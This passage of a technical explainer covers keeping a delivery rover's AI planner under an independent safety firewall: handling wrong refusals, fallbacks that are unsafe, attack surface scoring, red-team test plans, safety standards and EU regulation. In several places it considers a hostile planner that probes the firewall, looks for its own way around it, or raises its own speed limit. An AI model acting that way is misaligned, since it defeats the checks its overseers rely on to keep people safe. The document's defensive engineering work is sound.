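The rover's firewall can't prevent this attack, because a speed of zero is a valid command and refusing it would be dangerous. But it can make the planner's caution less important. If the firewall has its own distance sensor and an emergency stop button, the rover will stop for a wall or for a person who presses the button, however the planner interprets a voice in the street. The builders can then let the planner slow down and ask an operator about a warning it can't confirm. The rover still depends on the planner's judgement for hazards that the firewall has no sensor for, such as a gas leak.

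### The cost of refusing good commands

A firewall can strand the rover even when the planner's proposals are good. Suppose a noisy distance sensor causes it to refuse one good proposal in 100,000. At 100 proposals a second, that happens about every 17 minutes. The effect depends on what the firewall does next. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is safe again, and latched systems, which keep the backup controller in charge until some release condition is met.

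A single wrong refusal by an unlatched firewall brakes the rover for 10 milliseconds and slows it by 0.015 m/s, which nobody would notice. If the firewall latches and waits for an operator, the same refusal ends the delivery. Nesti and colleagues used this kind of latch in the zone closest to an obstacle. SafeGate's runtime monitor is stricter and rejects all further actions after any violation.

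A latch does protect against a hostile planner that keeps testing the boundary, because the planner loses control of the machine each time a command is refused. The rover's builders could combine the two designs by returning control after an isolated refusal and latching after, say, 20 refusals within a second.

Some refusals are wrong because the rule doesn't fit the emergency. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled pilot might release the parachute when the conditions for release aren't met, to slow the drone before a head-on crash. DATUM would block that command. They accept this drawback because unskilled pilots can also wreck a drone by mistake.

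### When stopping is itself unsafe

The rover's fallback controller brakes to a standstill. Self-driving cars have a similar fallback, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Typically the car slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this relies on an assumption that less movement means less risk, and they collect public reports of cases where it didn't hold:

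- In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked them.
- In 2024 several cars in Austin pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In 2025 a food-delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine.
- In 2026 a self-driving car in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

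These are individual incidents, mostly from news reports and official complaints. They show that a stopped vehicle can endanger people without touching them, but not how often this happens or how many collisions the same fallback prevented.

Stopping can also be dangerous for the vehicle and those around it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a fallback manoeuvre to respect the safety limits throughout, and warns that the manoeuvre might provoke a collision. If the rover brakes hard, for example, a cyclist close behind could run into it. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a roadside stop may also become unsafe as traffic changes, so the vehicle should leave as soon as it can, perhaps for a better place a little further on.

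*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines a system as fail-safe if, after a fault, it moves to a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state, and fail-unsafe if it can't maintain one. By that definition, a rover that always brakes to a standstill after a fault is fail-safe on a pavement but fail-unsafe in the middle of a road.

Hobbs and colleagues offer a way to build this into the firewall. They define a backup set of states in which the machine can safely remain for as long as necessary. For a ground vehicle this is usually standing still in a safe place, for an aircraft it can be flying in a circle, and for a spacecraft it can be a safe orbit. A state counts as safe if the backup controller can take the machine from there into the backup set without breaking a rule on the way.

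The rover's builders can define its backup set as standing still anywhere except on a road. At full speed, the rover takes four seconds to cross a road six metres wide. If the planner fails halfway, the fallback controller should finish the crossing, as long as the distance sensor shows a clear path. The firewall should also keep the rover at the kerb unless the fallback controller could complete the crossing alone.

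This would require adding to the firewall a map of the crossings and a position sensor that the planner can't influence, and the fallback controller would have to steer as well as brake. A person standing at the far kerb could still leave the rover stuck in the road. The extra parts would all join the trusted computing base, so the builders may prefer to choose routes that avoid roads, or to let the rover cross only while an operator is watching and can drive it to the other side.

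## How can the separation be tested and certified?

Before the rover goes on sale, its builders have to convince others that the planner can't get around the firewall. They can count the places an attacker could target, hire testers to attack them, and check the design against published standards. European law will soon require some of this evidence.

### Counting the ways in

Manadhata and Wing (2005), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed comparing two versions of a system by how exposed they are, instead of by counting known bugs. The method starts with a list of everything an attacker could use, in three groups:

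- **Methods:** functions that take in data from outside (entry points) or send it out (exit points)
- **Channels:** connections such as a network port or a cable
- **Data items:** stored data, such as files, that the attacker can write and the system later reads, or the reverse

These items are not equally dangerous, so each one gets a weight:

contribution = damage potential / effort

*Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) summarises how to choose values for damage potential and effort. Damage potential depends on a method's privilege, a channel's type or a data item's type. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker needs first. Adding up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data items gives three totals.

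This example applies the method to two versions of the rover, using invented weights. It assumes the attacker controls the planner's computer. Damage potential is 5 for full control of the firewall, 3 for partial control or a general network protocol, and 1 for a cable that carries only fixed messages. Effort is 1 for anything the planner's computer can reach by itself and 5 for anything that also needs a signature and a technician at the switch.

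| | General remote-call interface | Fixed 32-byte message |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | 4 functions with full control, 8 with partial control, 1 update function: 20 + 24 + 1 = **45** | 1 message reader with full control, 1 status sender with partial control, 1 update function: 5 + 3 + 1 = **9** |
| **Channels** | 2 network ports: **6** | 1 serial cable: **1** |
| **Data items** | 2 files that the planner can write, 1 update file: 6 + 1 = **7** | 1 update file: **1** |

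The fixed message has the lower total in all three groups, so the builders don't have to decide how many files are as bad as one function. The next part to work on is the message reader, which accounts for 5 of the 9 points. The builders could reduce its score to 3 by running it with fewer privileges, as OpenSSH does with its exposed worker. *Measuring Security in 5G and Future Networks* uses the same three groups to track how a network's exposure changes after an event, and the rover's builders could likewise recalculate the totals after every firmware change.

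An attack surface score of 9 rather than 45 doesn't make the rover five times as secure. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, a larger surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. The theory doesn't establish how many of them will work, and one working attack is enough. Even a small interface can have many flaws. Apache's interface for add-on modules, for example, had only one function but 71 bugs.

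The count can also fall when security gets worse. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security. Removing the firewall's own distance sensor from the rover would eliminate a channel and lower the count, but the firewall could no longer enforce the wall rule. The survey also discusses counting only the parts that attackers have used before, with the caveat that they may use other parts in future.

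The most serious gap is that the builders can count only the routes they have thought of, so a forgotten wire from the planner's computer to the motor bus does not affect the score.

### Testing from the planner's side

The testers should therefore start with root access to the planner's computer, the planner's key, the source code and the wiring diagrams. If they had to break into that computer first, they might spend weeks attacking its Wi-Fi and never reach the firewall. DARPA's red team had similar access on the Little Bird helicopter. By contrast, Fokou injected tool calls directly at the validator, which left the process boundary untested.

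The testers also need a recorder on the motor link that is independent of the firewall, because the firewall can't log commands that bypass it.

| Test | Claim it supports | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Send motor commands over every connection the planner's computer has, declared or not | No command reaches the motors without the check | The recorder shows a command that the firewall didn't send |
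| Offer altered, unsigned and outdated firmware, and remote settings above the on-site limit | Nobody can weaken the firewall from the planner's side | The firewall installs a file or applies a looser limit |
| Send random and boundary-value messages | The firewall accepts only the commands in the definition | It accepts an illegal command, crashes or restarts |
| Overload the memory and the link | The planner can't delay the firewall past its deadline | A check finishes late, or the watchdog brakes late |
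| Cut the power, restore it, and lower the voltage slowly | The rover moves only while the firewall works | The wheels turn before the firewall is ready, or it accepts a message recorded before the cut |
| Crash and restart the planner at full speed | The rover stops without the planner's help | It travels more than 0.90 m, or moves again without a fresh valid command |
| Crash and restart the firewall at full speed | The motor controllers stop when the firewall goes silent | The wheels keep following the last command |

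(The 0.90 m assumes a watchdog timeout of 0.1 s and brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s².)

In a simple version of the first test, the testers unplug the firewall and try to turn the wheels from the planner's computer. If a wheel moves, complete mediation has failed. If nothing moves, the motor controllers may just be waiting for the firewall's regular messages, so the testers should repeat the attempt with the firewall running and holding the rover still.

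In the message test, the testers have to tag their bad messages with the planner's key, because otherwise the later checks would never run. Random values are good at finding crashes but poor at finding small mistakes in a limit. Suppose the firewall wrongly accepts 1,501 mm/s. A tester who tries the values around each limit finds this with one message. A tester who puts random values in the speed and turn-rate fields would need about 2.1 million messages on average, or six hours at 100 a second, because the speed has to be exactly 1,501 and the turn rate has to be legal. The testers should also try 32,768, where a program that reads the field as a signed number starts to misread it.

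The tests should include legal commands too. A firewall that refuses everything would pass most of the table.

How often to repeat a test depends on how rare the fault might be. If each attempt has a probability p of exposing it, n attempts expose it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the firewall spends one millisecond of every second saving its sequence number, and a power cut during that millisecond corrupts the number. A cut at a random moment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling within that millisecond. Testers need about 3,000 cuts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A relay that cuts the power every 30 seconds can do this in 25 hours.

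If testers find no holes in the separation, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the testers are. The builders can check this by planting a few holes in one test rover, such as a live debug port or a connection to the motor bus, and counting how many the testers find. comma.ai similarly plants errors in the panda's code to test its own checking tools. If the testers miss half of the planted holes, their failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that there are none.

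### What the standards ask

Tests alone can't show that dangerous failures are as rare as the safety standards require. For a safety function in constant use, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours at safety integrity level 2. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the builders would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running nonstop, one rover would take 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 rovers would take 125 days. The failure limit applies to random hardware failures. For software, the standard instead prescribes development methods, reviews and tests that depend on the level.

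If safety software and other software share a computer, IEC 61508 requires developers to treat all of it as safety software unless they can show in the safety case that failures in the other software can't harm the safety functions. They have to show this for both memory and processor time. Without that evidence, the rover's planner would have to meet the same requirements as the firewall.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes between freedom from interference and independence. Freedom from interference means that a failure in one component can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard's guidance covers interference through timing, memory and exchanged messages. Independence also rules out failures with a shared cause. If one battery powers both the planner's computer and a microcontroller with its own memory, the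 microcontroller could be free from interference by the planner's software but would not be independent of the computer.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, so it wouldn't apply directly to a delivery rover. It requires each safety function, such as an emergency stop or a monitored speed limit, to reach a specified level of reliability. The 2025 edition also addresses cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The rover's builders could likewise list "never exceed 1.5 m/s" and "brake within 0.1 s of the last valid command" as separate safety functions, each with its own reliability target and tests.

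IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems, addresses attacks by dividing a system into zones and the conduits that connect them. It requires safety equipment to have its own zone. If the designers can't separate the equipment, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Anderson similarly argued that any program not subject to the check becomes part of the security apparatus. The standard also defines four security levels, which range from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources.

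ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to trace the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. One rating method considers the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment. A planner that looks for a way around its firewall would rate as dangerous on several of these factors. An engineer who assumes the attacker is an outsider with a few weeks would rate the same path as much less feasible.

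### Faults that choose their moment

A safety analysis can multiply the probabilities of independent faults because one fault doesn't make another more likely. If each of two speed sensors fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But an intruder who can write to a bus that both sensors share can falsify both readings whenever doing so helps the attack.

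The safety and security analyses therefore have to consider each hazard together. Suppose the stored speed limit is too high. A safety engineer looks for accidental causes, such as a flipped bit, and relies on the second stored copy to catch the error. A security engineer looks for ways someone could raise the limit on purpose. An attacker who can write to the firewall's memory can change both copies, so protection against that attack has to come from the update switch and the separation between the firewall and the planner.

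The engineers also have to compare their remedies, because a security measure such as a lockout after bad tags can create a hazard by stranding the rover in a road. IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and ISO 26262 requires an organisation's safety and cybersecurity teams to communicate. Neither standard resolves such conflicts for a particular rover, so the engineers should review the list of hazards together, and again whenever either side changes something.

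### What European law requires

Two European Union laws will apply to most machines of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers safety, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of products with digital elements. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* reproduces the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act.

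| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive of 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies |
| 2 August 2028 | The latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

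The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary cars, which have their own approval system, but a slow pavement rover would probably count as machinery. The regulation doesn't mention firewalls or prescribe a microcontroller. It sets out what the finished machine must achieve, and several of its requirements match the rover's design closely:

- Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation.
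- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that matter for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- Faults in the hardware or logic, and the loss or return of power or a network connection, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
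- The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of changes to it, including legitimate ones.

The phrase "third parties" fits an outsider with root access better than a planner that looks for its own way around the check. Another requirement covers the planner more directly. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the regulation forbids dangerous changes to settings or rules, whether the changes are "generated by the machinery" or made by operators. A planner that could raise its own speed limit would break this rule even without an attack.

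The machine must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. The firewall should store this log itself, since an attacker with root access could edit a copy on the planner's computer. One 64-byte record a week comes to about 17 kilobytes over five years. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for a year. If that applied to the rover, recording 32 bytes for every proposal, eight hours a day for a year, would take about 34 gigabytes. That is too much for a typical microcontroller but fits on a memory card.

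Keeping the firewall simple can also make approval easier. A separately sold unit that applies fixed safety rules falls under Part B of the regulation's first annex. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that products in Part B need an outside assessor only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied the harmonised standards. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning always need one. Gowling WLG reads this rule as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. It is arguable whether the wording covers a neural network that never changes after installation, so builders who use one to detect people should settle the question early. The planner should fall outside this rule as long as no safety function depends on it.

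Official standards still lag behind these requirements. InfoCom's *Τι φέρνει ο νέος κανονισμός μηχανημάτων της ΕΕ στον τομέα της κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), based on material from the manufacturer ABB, describes EN 50742, a new standard on protection against corruption, as the most direct way to comply. Builders also have to consider cybersecurity for offline machines, because a CAN bus counts as a network too, as a security specialist at the manufacturer Danfoss points out in Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*.

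The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and design it accordingly. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces two of the main rules: the product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise, with secure default settings. A rover with the 2024 OpenSSH flaw would break the first rule, and one that relied on ROS 2 messages with security switched off would probably break the second. The act also requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces, but it doesn't require them to use Manadhata and Wing's score. It classes hypervisors as important products that need an outside assessment, but containing one doesn't by itself make a rover an important product.

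Reporting duties already apply, even to products sold before the act takes full effect. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The act requires automatic security updates by default "where applicable", which could conflict with the firewall's programming switch. Nightly updates at the depot automate every step except pressing the switch, and the builders should record in the risk assessment why a person has to do that.

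Rules specific to AI are further behind. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves a gap, giving the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), however, states that the general safety requirements still apply in full and that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime.

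The confederation is right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent yet for the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data. This gap matters little for a firewall that compares numbers and reads a distance sensor, but much more for one that relies on a neural network to find people, because the law will contain little guidance on testing that network until the new requirements apply.
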